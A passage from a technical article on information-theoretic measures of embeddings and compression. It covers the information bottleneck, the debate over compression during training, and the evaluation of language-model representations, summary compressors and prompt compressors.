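Tegmark and Wu proved that a grouping can be optimal only if each group covers an unbroken interval of W. Suppose one group contains images with low and high values of W and another contains images in between. We can then swap equally large slices between the two groups so that each keeps its size but their average probabilities move further apart. The entropy stays the same and the information about Y rises, so the original grouping was not optimal. This result greatly shortens the search. Four inputs allow 15 groupings, of which 8 use unbroken intervals. Twenty inputs allow about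 52 trillion, of which 524,288 do.

One test of the method used CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, the two classes that classifiers confuse most often. Half of the pictures show cats, so the label's entropy H(Y) is 1 bit.

| What the code records | Entropy of the code (bits) | Information about the species (bits) | Share of what W has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's best guess | 1.00 | 0.570 | 82% |
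| One of five groups | 1.95 | 0.688 | 99% |
| The exact probability W | Unlimited | 0.697 | 100% |

In the five groups, the share of cats was about 2, 12, 31, 69 and 97 per cent. Moving the cut-off for the single guess from 0.50 to 0.51 raised its information only in the fifth decimal place, so a better threshold could not make up for the missing groups. A tester can plot any code for the same task on this plane. For example, a code with an entropy of 6 bits and 0.68 bits of information about the species is clearly too large.

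For noise-free embeddings, the frontier between entropy and information about Y is bumpy. Adding a tiny group with probability ε raises the entropy by roughly ε·log(1/ε) but raises the information only in proportion to ε, so a very small extra group adds too much entropy for the information it provides. The best points are the "corners", where the embedding carries as much information as its number of groups allows. Noise-free embeddings can't fill the gaps between corners by choosing at random between two embeddings, which is what straightens out the bottleneck curve. A method that optimises a weighted sum of entropy and information therefore jumps from one corner to another as the weight β changes. In a simulated problem with a known solution, Tegmark and Wu tried 20,000 weights with the standard iterative algorithm and found six points, most of them slightly below the true frontier.

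The ceiling of 0.697 bits is the information that the classifier extracted, and the photographs may contain more. The five groups therefore keep 99 per cent of what this classifier found. The method also works only for two classes.

### The rate of a noise-free network

Rate is not a useful measure for most embeddings, because they are continuous and come from networks without noise. The input determines every one of the output's infinitely many decimal places. Cvitkovic and Koliander explain that if X is continuous, I(X;f(X)) is infinite for every continuous function f that is not constant. The rate is infinite whether a network keeps one blurry feature of an image or the whole image, so the lowest rate no longer identifies a minimal sufficient embedding.

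The rate calculated from a finite sample is finite, but if a network, trained or untrained, gives every input a different code, the rate depends only on the size of the sample. For 10,000 different images it is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, and for 100,000 it is 16.6 bits.

Researchers have usually avoided the problem by binning each coordinate or adding noise before they calculate, but the answer then depends on the bins or the noise. If they add noise of a fixed size to every coordinate, multiplying the embedding by 10 adds up to ½ log₂ 100 = 3.3 bits per coordinate, although a linear classifier could undo the change by dividing its weights by 10.

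Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, show how binning can make information appear to be lost. They take a single input with a bell-curve distribution, multiply it by a weight and pass it through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. They then sort the output into 30 bins of equal width. If the weight is tiny, all the outputs are near zero and occupy a few bins. With a weight of about 0.9, they spread almost evenly over all 30, and the measured rate is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. If the weight is very large, nearly every output falls in one of the two end bins, close to −1 or 1, and the measured rate falls towards 1 bit.

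Weights usually grow during training, so the measured rate rises and then falls, even though the true rate is infinite throughout. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, half of the inputs land in the zero bin and the others spread over more and more bins, so the measured rate only rises.

The problem doesn't arise if the finished system rounds its embeddings, because the rounding is then part of the embedding. An embedding of 512 numbers that a database stores at 8 bits each has a rate of at most 4,096 bits. Compressing a large number of the stored embeddings with a lossless program gives a tighter upper limit.

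Cvitkovic and Koliander propose another measure for continuous embeddings, conserved differential information:

C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − E[log J_f(X)]

Here H is the version of entropy for continuous variables, and J_f measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around each input. Multiplying X by 10 raises both terms by log₂ 10 bits, so C stays the same. If f drops the sign of a number whose distribution is symmetric around zero, C falls by exactly 1 bit. Further processing never increases C, and it leaves C unchanged only if the processing can be reversed almost everywhere. However, calculating J_f takes a lot of computation. Cvitkovic and Koliander used C in training and calculated J_f for only a fraction of the images, but training still took about eight times as long as usual.

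### The dispute over compression during training

The problem with bins was central to a long argument about whether ordinary training makes networks compress their inputs. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby started it in 2017 with a paper that later became part of a doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021). They tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label, and reported a short first phase in which the network reduces its errors, followed by a long phase in which the layers lose information about the input. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network using a small random batch of examples at a time. They also suggested that compression explains why networks do well on new data.

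If this were correct, a tester could assume without checking that a well-trained embedding is close to minimal. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code. The network had seven hidden layers of 2 to 12 units each and classified 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. With tanh, the measured rate rose and then fell, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found. With ReLU, it rose throughout. A larger network trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference, although Saxe and colleagues used a different estimator for that network.

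They also found that networks trained on all the data at once, without random batches, compressed about as much as the others, so the randomness did not cause the compression. In linear networks, where they could calculate the mutual information exactly (assuming some noise in the layer), none compressed, yet some did well on new data and others did badly.

According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a study of networks with rounded values, the reply to this criticism was "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Saxe and colleagues are right that a better estimator cannot settle the matter, because the true value is infinite and any finite value comes from assuming noise that the network does not contain.

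In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) studied networks that actually add noise to every layer, which makes the rate finite, and developed a method to estimate it. In some of these networks, the rate fell during training because the embeddings of inputs from the same class moved closer together. When a cluster becomes tight compared with the noise, the noise makes its members indistinguishable. They concluded that the earlier studies with bins had been measuring this clustering. The networks in those studies did change, but the change was in how the points were arranged, and a network without noise loses no information when its points move closer together.

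The link between compression and performance on new data is weak. Bernhard Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), mentions a tanh network that compressed even though it badly overfitted its training data. Of the 21 studies that *Information Bottleneck* lists from this review, six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Ziv Goldfeld and Yury Polyanskiy conclude in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) that any link between compression and generalisation is not a simple causal one.

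Adilova, Petzka and colleagues ran the most recent large test, in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026). They trained about 500 networks of eight designs, including transformers, on five data sets of images and text. All the networks contained noise. Some learned how much noise to add to each input's embedding. The others multiplied their units by random numbers around 1, and the researchers proved that this second kind of noise keeps the rate finite for a wide class of activation functions. They then compared the estimated information about the input with the tightness of the class clusters at the end of training.

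Low information about the input did not reliably go with tight clusters, and under some training settings the correlation between the two changed sign. A small simulation suggests this is because information can be low either when clusters are tight or when noise is strong enough to blur loose clusters. A measure of clustering responds only to tightness. Adilova and colleagues suspect that how well a network generalises influences both quantities, but leave this for later work.

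A tester therefore cannot assume that training has made an embedding minimal, and should not report a rate estimated by binning as a property of the network. It is often more useful to choose something the embedding should have dropped and measure how much of it remains. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on a task for which only some of the inputs were relevant. During training, the network's information about the irrelevant inputs fell, while its total information about the input rose. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

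### When the input determines the label

The information bottleneck curve becomes uninformative if every input has only one possible label, as is assumed for most classification data sets. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the curve then consists of two straight lines. Along the first, each additional bit of rate adds one bit of information about the label, until both reach H(Y). After that the curve is flat.

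They prove this with an embedding that looks up the correct label, then outputs it with probability α and outputs 0 otherwise. Since the embedding depends on the input only through the label, it has exactly as much information about X as about Y. Increasing α from 0 to 1 moves it along the whole rising line, so every point on that line is optimal, even though the embedding only discards the label at random. If the task is to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, this embedding scores as well at a low rate as one that groups border collies with golden retrievers and keeps teapots separate.

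The curve's shape also makes the usual way of exploring it fail. For every β above 1, the best embedding is a copy of the label, and for every β below 1 it is a constant. At β = 1, all the points on the rising line are equally good. Kolchinsky and colleagues solve this by penalising the square of the rate, which gives one best point for each setting of β.

They demonstrated both objectives on handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy layer of two units. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, ten tight clusters (one for each digit), and a single cluster. The squared penalty produced solutions with ten, six, three and one clusters as the penalty grew. The groups were arbitrary, however. One solution put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another, and the other eight digits in a third, while other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently.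 The ten digits are about equally common, so any split into groups of eight, one and one has nearly the same rate and the same information about the digit.

These results also contradict the idea that a network's layers trade information about the input against information about the label. If the last layer classifies every example correctly, it and every earlier layer must contain all H(Y) bits of information about the label. The layers can then differ only in what other information they keep.

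These problems remain approximately when the labels are almost determined by the inputs. They do not arise in the four-input example, because both outcomes are possible for every input, which makes the curve bend everywhere. With clean labels, a tester can learn from the curve only whether the rate exceeds H(Y). For ten balanced classes H(Y) is 3.32 bits, and almost every embedding in use exceeds it. This excess is a fault only if nobody will ever use the embedding for another target.

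### Catching networks that merely copy

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) tests minimality with probes rather than mutual information. Its method, the functional information bottleneck, comes from a debate in neuroscience about whether brains and artificial networks calculate probabilities internally. An earlier study trained a network to estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy cues, froze it, and built it into a larger network with a third cue. The larger network performed optimally, which seemed to show that the frozen part represented how uncertain its estimate was. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that the larger network would have performed equally well if the frozen part had passed on the two cues unchanged.

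Their method trains two strong probes on each network's hidden layer:

1. The posterior probe has to recover the correct probability distribution of the hidden quantity, which they can calculate exactly because the data are simulated. If it succeeds, the layer is close to sufficient.
2. The input probe has to reconstruct the original inputs. If it succeeds, the layer is not minimal.

They benchmark the scores against a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer copies the input, and a hand-built layer that encodes only the correct distribution.

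In the first of three tasks, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded to the same quantity, with a strength that varied from trial to trial, and a network with 200 hidden units had to estimate that quantity. In the second, each group responded to a different quantity and the network had to estimate the sum of the two quantities. In the third, a recurrent network with 13 hidden units processed 40 noisy measurements one at a time and had to track a moving value.

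In the first two tasks, the posterior probe did well, but the input probe recovered the inputs about as well as it did from the copycat. The networks had rearranged their inputs without discarding irrelevant parts, such as the strength of the responses. In a partial exception, when Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on weak responses and tested them on stronger ones, some networks did drop information about the input late in training. By then they had also lost information about how uncertainty varied between trials, and behaved like a network that estimates the average correctly but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial.

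The recurrent networks discarded some of the older measurements, but much less than the ideal method would. Although the networks' estimates were accurate, their hidden states were also worse than either benchmark for recovering the correct distribution. Cutting the hidden layer to 5 units, which should have forced the network to summarise, did not change this.

Input probes, like other probes, give more reliable evidence when they succeed than when they fail. Kalburge and Lengyel's main finding, that the networks were not minimal, is based on input probes that succeeded.

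They also define a weaker standard, under which an embedding may keep irrelevant information as long as a linear probe can read off the correct distribution. This standard suits an embedding that will have several uses. The networks did not consistently meet it either. In the second task, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was about the same before and after training.

The exact distribution of real images is unknown, but a tester can approximate the ideal embedding, like Tegmark and Wu's W, with the class probabilities from a strong, calibrated classifier. The copycat can be the raw input or a very large embedding of it. If an input probe reconstructs X-rays almost as well from the tested embedding as from the copycat, the tested embedding contains far more information than the diagnosis requires.

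### How many dimensions the task needs

An engineer cannot tell from a low rate how many numbers an embedding should have. For n classes, n − 1 numbers are always enough, since they can be the probabilities of all but one class. For a target with many dimensions, such as the next frames of a video, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, propose estimating how many numbers are needed using critics, the networks that score how well x and y match.

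Each critic compresses x and y to k numbers before comparing them. As in the protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues, one increases k until the estimated mutual information stops rising. The estimated dimension is the smallest k at which the estimate levels off.

The usual separable critic overestimates the dimension because it can only multiply matching numbers in the two codes and add up the products, so it needs extra numbers to capture a more complicated relationship. Gulati and colleagues hid four pairs of correlated, normally distributed variables, with 2 bits of information in total, inside 500 observed dimensions. The separable critic's information estimate levelled off at five dimensions instead of four. It overestimated the dimension by much more when they used one hidden pair whose values fell into eight clusters. They then used a "hybrid" critic, which passes the two codes to a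 small extra network that can combine them freely. Its estimate levelled off at the correct dimension in both cases, and measurement noise lowered the estimated information but not the estimated dimension.

Training a critic for every k is slow, so they also offer a shortcut. They train one hybrid critic with many more numbers than necessary, for example 64, and calculate how strongly each direction in the code for x varies together with its counterpart in the code for y. From these strengths σᵢ they calculate the participation ratio:

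effective dimension = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

If four directions have strength 1 and the rest have strength 0, the result is 16/4 = 4. A weak extra direction adds only a little, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 2.1²/2.01 ≈ 2.2.

In the simulations, about 1,000 samples were enough to get the correct dimension. Gulati and colleagues then tested the method on videos of pendulums, with two past frames as X and two future frames as Y. From physics, we know that a single pendulum's state has two dimensions, its angle and its speed, and a double pendulum's has four. The method found the correct dimension for both, from as few as about a hundred samples.

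The estimate fails if the information per dimension is too small or there are too few samples to pick out every direction. The participation ratio also gives little weight to weak directions by design, but a weak direction can matter, like the rare detail in a scan that reveals a disease. An estimate of four therefore does not prove that four numbers are enough. The tester can check by training an embedding with four numbers and running the paired comparison on it. If the original input still improves the forecasts, the embedding needs more numbers or better training.

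## Applying the criteria to language models and text compressors

Several recent papers aim for the best possible compression with language models, or with programs that shorten text for them, or report coming close to it. We can check such reports using sufficiency and the information bottleneck curve, which gives the most information about Y that any embedding can keep at each rate.

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, brings models close to an optimal compression of their training data.

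### Measuring the information in a language model

Here Z is the hidden state for one token, X is the text up to and including that token, and Y is the text after it. Conklin and colleagues call I(X;Z) the model's complexity and I(Y;Z) its expressivity. They estimate both with a method from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), which is a softer version of binning:

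1. Rescale each hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw 100 random directions and calculate the cosine between the hidden state and each of them.
3. Turn the 100 cosines into weights that add up to 1, with more weight on closer directions.
4. Average the weights over all tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for each group of tokens with the same label, for example all the places where the current token is "dog", and subtract the average entropy of the groups from the total.

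Each entropy is divided by its maximum, log 100, and the results are averaged over the model's layers. The method needs little enough memory and computation to use on large models. Binning every coordinate would take too much memory, and clustering would need a separate run for each layer and each saved copy of the model.

The result is the information that a label shares with a very coarse code. The code replaces each hidden state with one of the 100 directions, drawn at random according to the weights, so it can hold at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. In the largest model followed through training, a hidden state has 5,120 numbers in each of 64 layers.

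The labels are coarse too. Most long passages occur only once, so nobody can estimate how hidden states vary for a given passage. Conklin and colleagues therefore label the preceding text by its last one, two, three or four tokens, and the following text by the same number of its first tokens. They sample 10,000 texts of at most 512 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web pages.

### What happened during pretraining

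OLMo2 is a family of open models whose developers publish copies saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the information about the following text rose at first. Around when the prediction loss began to flatten, the information about the current token started to fall, while the information about the next token stayed about the same. With windows of three or four tokens, both fell.

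OLMo2 32B behaved similarly, but the 1B version completed only the rise. Its complexity and expressivity then fluctuated, and it moved slowly away from what Conklin and colleagues treat as the optimum. Pythia 6.9B, from another model family, was still in the rising phase when its training ended, possibly because it had seen much less text. OLMo2 7B followed the same overall path with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other text collections. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* uses another measure of entropy and finds that models repeatedly alternate between memorising and compressing during pretraining, so the single turn to compression may depend on the measure.

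Conklin and colleagues also compared 75 finished open models from several families and found that all of them were near the line where I(Y;Z) equals I(X;Z). They conclude that these models have nearly optimal representations.

### Why a score of 1 is the wrong target

To compare models, they divide one quantity by the other:

score = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

They call this optimality and expect it to approach 1 for representations near any point on the bound. The four-input example shows that this expectation fails for the real information bottleneck curve.

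| Embedding | Rate (bits) | Information about Y (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X itself (minimal sufficient) | 2 | 0.360 | 0.18 |
| A | 1 | 0.189 | 0.19 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.357 | 0.24 |
| Spam filter's grouping | 0.811 | 0.228 | 0.28 |
| A random guess at Y, drawn with the input's own probability | 0.360 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

X is the smallest sufficient representation and has the lowest score. The random guess has the highest, although it loses about two thirds of the information. In general, the curve starts at zero and never gets steeper, so the information about Y per bit of rate can only stay the same or fall as the rate increases. Among embeddings on the curve, those that keep less therefore score at least as high as those that keep more.

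The chain rule shows what a score of 1 requires. Since the program calculates Z from X alone,

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The score is 1 only if the last term is zero, meaning the embedding contains no information about the input beyond what Y provides. A copy of the label meets this condition when the input determines the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues studied that case, and there the curve rises along the line. But a token rarely determines the next one, and then the curve lies below the line.

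Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their line is generally looser than the true curve. They use it because it is enough to convey the idea and because the true curve for language is too hard to calculate. Calculating it with the iterative method of Tishby and colleagues would require finding the best possible encoding of natural language, and the method stopped converging for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

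Their other reason is that models stay far from the point where the curve levels off. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, they put that point at 0.7 of the maximum, while no model's token-level complexity ended above 0.15. They also checked that the iterative method finds the point where I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y). This does not support a straight line, because every information bottleneck curve levels off at that height, whatever its slope before then. Conklin's essay about the same research, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, correctly defines the bound as the most expressivity a representation can have at a given complexity.

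A high score can still be informative even though the line is loose. The true curve is never above the line, so a representation with a true score near 1 is also near the curve. It may still have lost almost all the information, because an embedding that keeps nothing is also on the curve. A low score is harder to interpret, since the embedding may be wasteful or the target may be hard to predict from the input.

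### Two reasons why the estimated scores may be too high

The line is a limit only if the program calculates Z from X alone. In these estimates X is the last one to four tokens, while the hidden state depends on up to 512. Suppose a poem rhymes ABAB, X is the latest line ending, and Y is the next one. At the end of the second line, a hidden state that recorded only the sound of the first ending would predict the third ending well but reveal nothing about the second, so its score could be far above 1. Conklin and colleagues found that some models appeared to cross the line when X was four tokens. They attribute this to sparse data, but information from earlier in the text could have the same effect.

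Sparse data can also push scores towards 1, because undersampled labels make the estimated information too high. The labels for X and Y come from the same texts, shifted by a few positions, so both estimates are too high by about the same amount. For example, if the true complexity is 0.05 and the true expressivity is 0.02, the score should be 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If the error adds 0.10 to each, the score becomes 0.12/0.15 = 0.8.

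Longer word sequences are rarer, so this error would make them look closer to optimal. Conklin and colleagues did find higher scores for wider windows, but they attribute the difference to training that rewards representing a token in its context. They also report that estimates for sequences of up to three tokens begin to stabilize by 5,000 texts. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would measure the error directly.

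The score also describes the coarse code, not the hidden state itself. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that the exact hidden state at the last token almost surely determines the whole text. If a text has 1,500 bits of entropy and the next token has 10 bits of entropy, the exact hidden state would have a score of at most 10/1,500 ≈ 0.007, whether or not the model is trained.

### What the correlations still show

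Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates with the average results of 47 models on six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, scientific knowledge and following instructions. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The complexity, expressivity and score are for single tokens.

| Estimate | Correlation with benchmark results |
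|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Score | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

These correlations do not depend on whether the line is the right optimum, so the measure can still be useful for ranking models. Models whose coarse codes reveal less about the current token, relative to what they reveal about the next one, tend to do better on benchmarks. With 47 independent models, a correlation of 0.52 would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.70. The real interval is probably wider, because the models come from only six families and models in a family share data and training methods.

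The last row uses pairs of answers to the same question, where human raters preferred one answer in each pair. It measures how much information the coarse code carries about whether an answer is the preferred one. With only two labels and 10,000 samples, undersampling is hardly a problem. The preferred answers in this data set are often the more correct ones, which may explain why the estimate correlates with good results on so many benchmarks.

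The score predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge but not in following instructions, where its correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for information about preferences. Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score to choose between saved copies of a model or to decide when to stop training, but they have not tested this. Calculating the score takes one pass through the sample for each model, which is much less computation than running many benchmarks.

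### Scoring summaries by mutual information

Many systems now use one language model to summarise a long document and another to answer questions from the summary. The summary is then the embedding Z, even though it consists of words. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) scores the summarising model, called the compressor, by the mutual information between document and summary.

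The estimate needs no critic, because a language model can calculate the probability p(z|x) that it would write summary z after reading document x. The program takes N documents, generates several summaries of each, and averages

ln [ p(z|x) / ( (1/N) Σ p(z|x′) ) ]

where x is the document that the summary came from and the sum runs over all N documents. Like InfoNCE, this measures how well one can pick out the right document among N, and it cannot exceed ln N. He and colleagues used 20 documents for patient records (LongHealth), financial reports (FinanceBench) and scientific papers (QASPER), so the ceiling was 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits. They describe the estimator as unbiased, but no estimator with a ceiling can be unbiased when the true value is above it. One exact date of birth in a summary can already carry more than 10 bits.

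Compressors with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues usually took the probabilities from a different model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Changing that model shifted all the estimates by the same amount, so the estimates can rank compressors but do not give a reliable number of bits.

Larger compressors had higher estimates. On the patient records, the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors reached the ceiling, and on the financial reports, compressors with 3 billion parameters already reached it. Differences in quality between summaries at the ceiling don't show up in the estimate.

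He and colleagues also divide the estimated information by the number of tokens in the summary. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 compressor conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. The information per summary was therefore only about 1.2 times as high, and most of the gain in bits per token came from the shorter summaries. Asking the compressors for three, six or nine sentences hardly changed the estimated information or the accuracy.

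### Information about the document is not information about the answer

In the terms used for embeddings, I(X;Z) is the rate, which includes everything the summary keeps, whether or not the question needs it. He et al. treat a high rate as good, while Conklin et al. prefer a low one. The rate does not measure the information gap, which depends on Y.

A summary that contained only the patient's name would identify which of 20 patient files it came from and reach the ceiling of 4.3 bits, but it would answer almost no medical question. One of the errors that He and colleagues report is similar. The question was which heart procedure a Mr Fisher had in May 1995. The summary names him and describes a hospital stay in 2020 in detail, but it omits the stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, which his file lists under "Other Diagnoses". In a third of the compressors' errors, the summary contained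 nothing that answered the question.

The estimate tracked performance on web pages, where the task was to find facts stated in the text. Its correlation with the answering model's perplexity was −0.84. Perplexity measures log-loss, so lower is better. The summaries came from Llama compressors of different sizes, and a larger compressor probably both identifies the document better and includes the answer more often. The correlation therefore supports using the estimate to compare similar compressors before a full test, but the estimate would not reveal a compressor that always omits one kind of fact.

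The accuracy results are more direct evidence. On the patient records, raising the compressor from 1 to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60 per cent, while raising the answering model from 70 to 405 billion improved it by only 12 per cent. With compressors of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the system was 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o alone. The summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the document does, but it was easier for the answering model to use.

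### How far prompt compressors are from the optimum

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that shorten a prompt before it goes to a fixed language model. The rate is the length of the shortened prompt divided by the original length. The distortion measures performance on the task, using the model's loss on the correct answer, such as its log-loss. The paper calculates the lowest average distortion that any compressor could reach at each average rate.

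They show that this limit can be found by solving a linear program. The method lists every possible shorter version of each prompt and runs the model on each version to record its loss. It then sets a penalty λ per unit of length and picks, for each prompt, the version with the lowest loss plus λ times its length. Raising λ makes the chosen versions shorter, and adjusting it until the average length meets the target gives the limit. At some targets, the method has to mix two versions. It can shorten some prompts more than others. For example, if halving one of two equally long prompts raises log-loss by 0.1 bits and halving the other raises it by 1 bit, a target of 75 per cent of the original length means halving only the first.

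The list of shorter versions grows extremely fast as a string gets longer, so the main test used strings of four to ten zeros and ones. The questions were in ordinary English, such as how many ones the string contains or whether it is a palindrome. Most existing compressors were far from the limit. The best was a new method by Nagle and colleagues, which uses the question to estimate how much each token matters and keeps every token above a threshold. It matched the limit on one of the seven questions and was the only method that did better than the best possible compressor that has no access to the question.

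For real text, they considered only versions made by deleting tokens, a restriction that had barely changed the limit on the binary strings. A prompt of 15 tokens then has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions. They used ten short prompts with four questions each and scored the answers by their similarity to a reference answer. The best versions gave much better answers than the full prompts, with about 70 per cent fewer tokens when the choice of version could depend on the question and about 40 per cent fewer when it could not. Every existing method was far from both limits.

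This distance is the most that compressors could improve, and practical ones may be able to close only part of it. The calculation chooses each version after trying it on the model and comparing the result with the correct answer, which a real compressor cannot do. Among 32,768 versions, some will produce the right answer by luck. The limit also allows the compressor to do the reasoning itself. For the palindrome question, it could work out the answer and send any string that happens to make the model give that answer.

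An exact calculation was impossible on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, so Nagle and colleagues searched for good deletions with about 4,000 model runs per prompt. Existing methods often beat the search when it ignored the question, so it had not found the optimum. When the search could use the question, it did far better than every existing method.

*Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) separates the causes of such losses. It bounds a model's extra risk on compressed recordings by the sum of the loss that even an ideal reader would suffer from the compression and the extra loss from the actual model's limits. A fixed language model's score, as in the work of Nagle and colleagues, combines the two. The paper also recommends plotting risk against both the information rate and the length in tokens, because rate and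 length can differ.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey, notes that practical methods routinely shorten prompts about 20-fold, while the proved limits mostly concern worst cases that real data do not resemble. According to the survey, the central unsolved problem is that no formula predicts how much compression is achievable for a given model and task.

### Sufficiency as a definition

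Several recent papers define a good compressed text or video as one sufficient for the task. In *AdmTree* (2025), the goal is to maximise the information shared by the compressed text and the correct answer, with a penalty for redundancy. *Graph of Agents* (2025) derives a similar goal by assuming an ideal reader, then extends it to imperfect readers by allowing for their errors. The 4-point gain over GPT-4o on patient records shows that this allowance can matter more than the loss from compression.

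Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EMCompress*, apply the idea to questions about videos. Their program cuts the video and rewrites the question, and the shortened pair (v, q) should satisfy

I((v,q);A) = I((V,Q);A)

where A is the answer and (V,Q) is the original pair. They make this practical by requiring that any reasonable question-answering model give the same answer to both pairs. Their tests, however, measure how well the chosen clips match human labels and how much the answers improve. Using the shortened pairs when answering questions raised performance by 33.7 per cent in relative terms. If the models had given the same answers to both pairs, performance could not have changed. The improvement shows that the shortened videos are easier to use, but it also means that the models did not meet the requirement, and it leaves the information gap unmeasured.

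The same difficulty arises for agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a long task. When the record of past steps becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a shorter one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything discarded is unavailable to the model for the rest of the session. *FOCUS* (2026) therefore requires the shorter record to give nearly the same probabilities for all of the agent's future steps as the full record. Answering one question correctly is much weaker evidence that the shorter record keeps enough information, since a later step may need a different detail. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) proves its results for true entropy and mutual information but uses a substitute score to decide which reasoning to delete, so its guarantees depend on how closely the score matches those quantities.

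The paired comparison can test such definitions by having the same language model answer each question twice, once from the summary alone and once from the summary plus the original document. If the full document is too much for the model to handle, the tester can add only the passages relevant to the question. For Mr Fisher, adding the line about the 1995 stent should lower the log-loss sharply, which would show that the summary had left it out, even if the summary had reached the ceiling of 4.3 bits.
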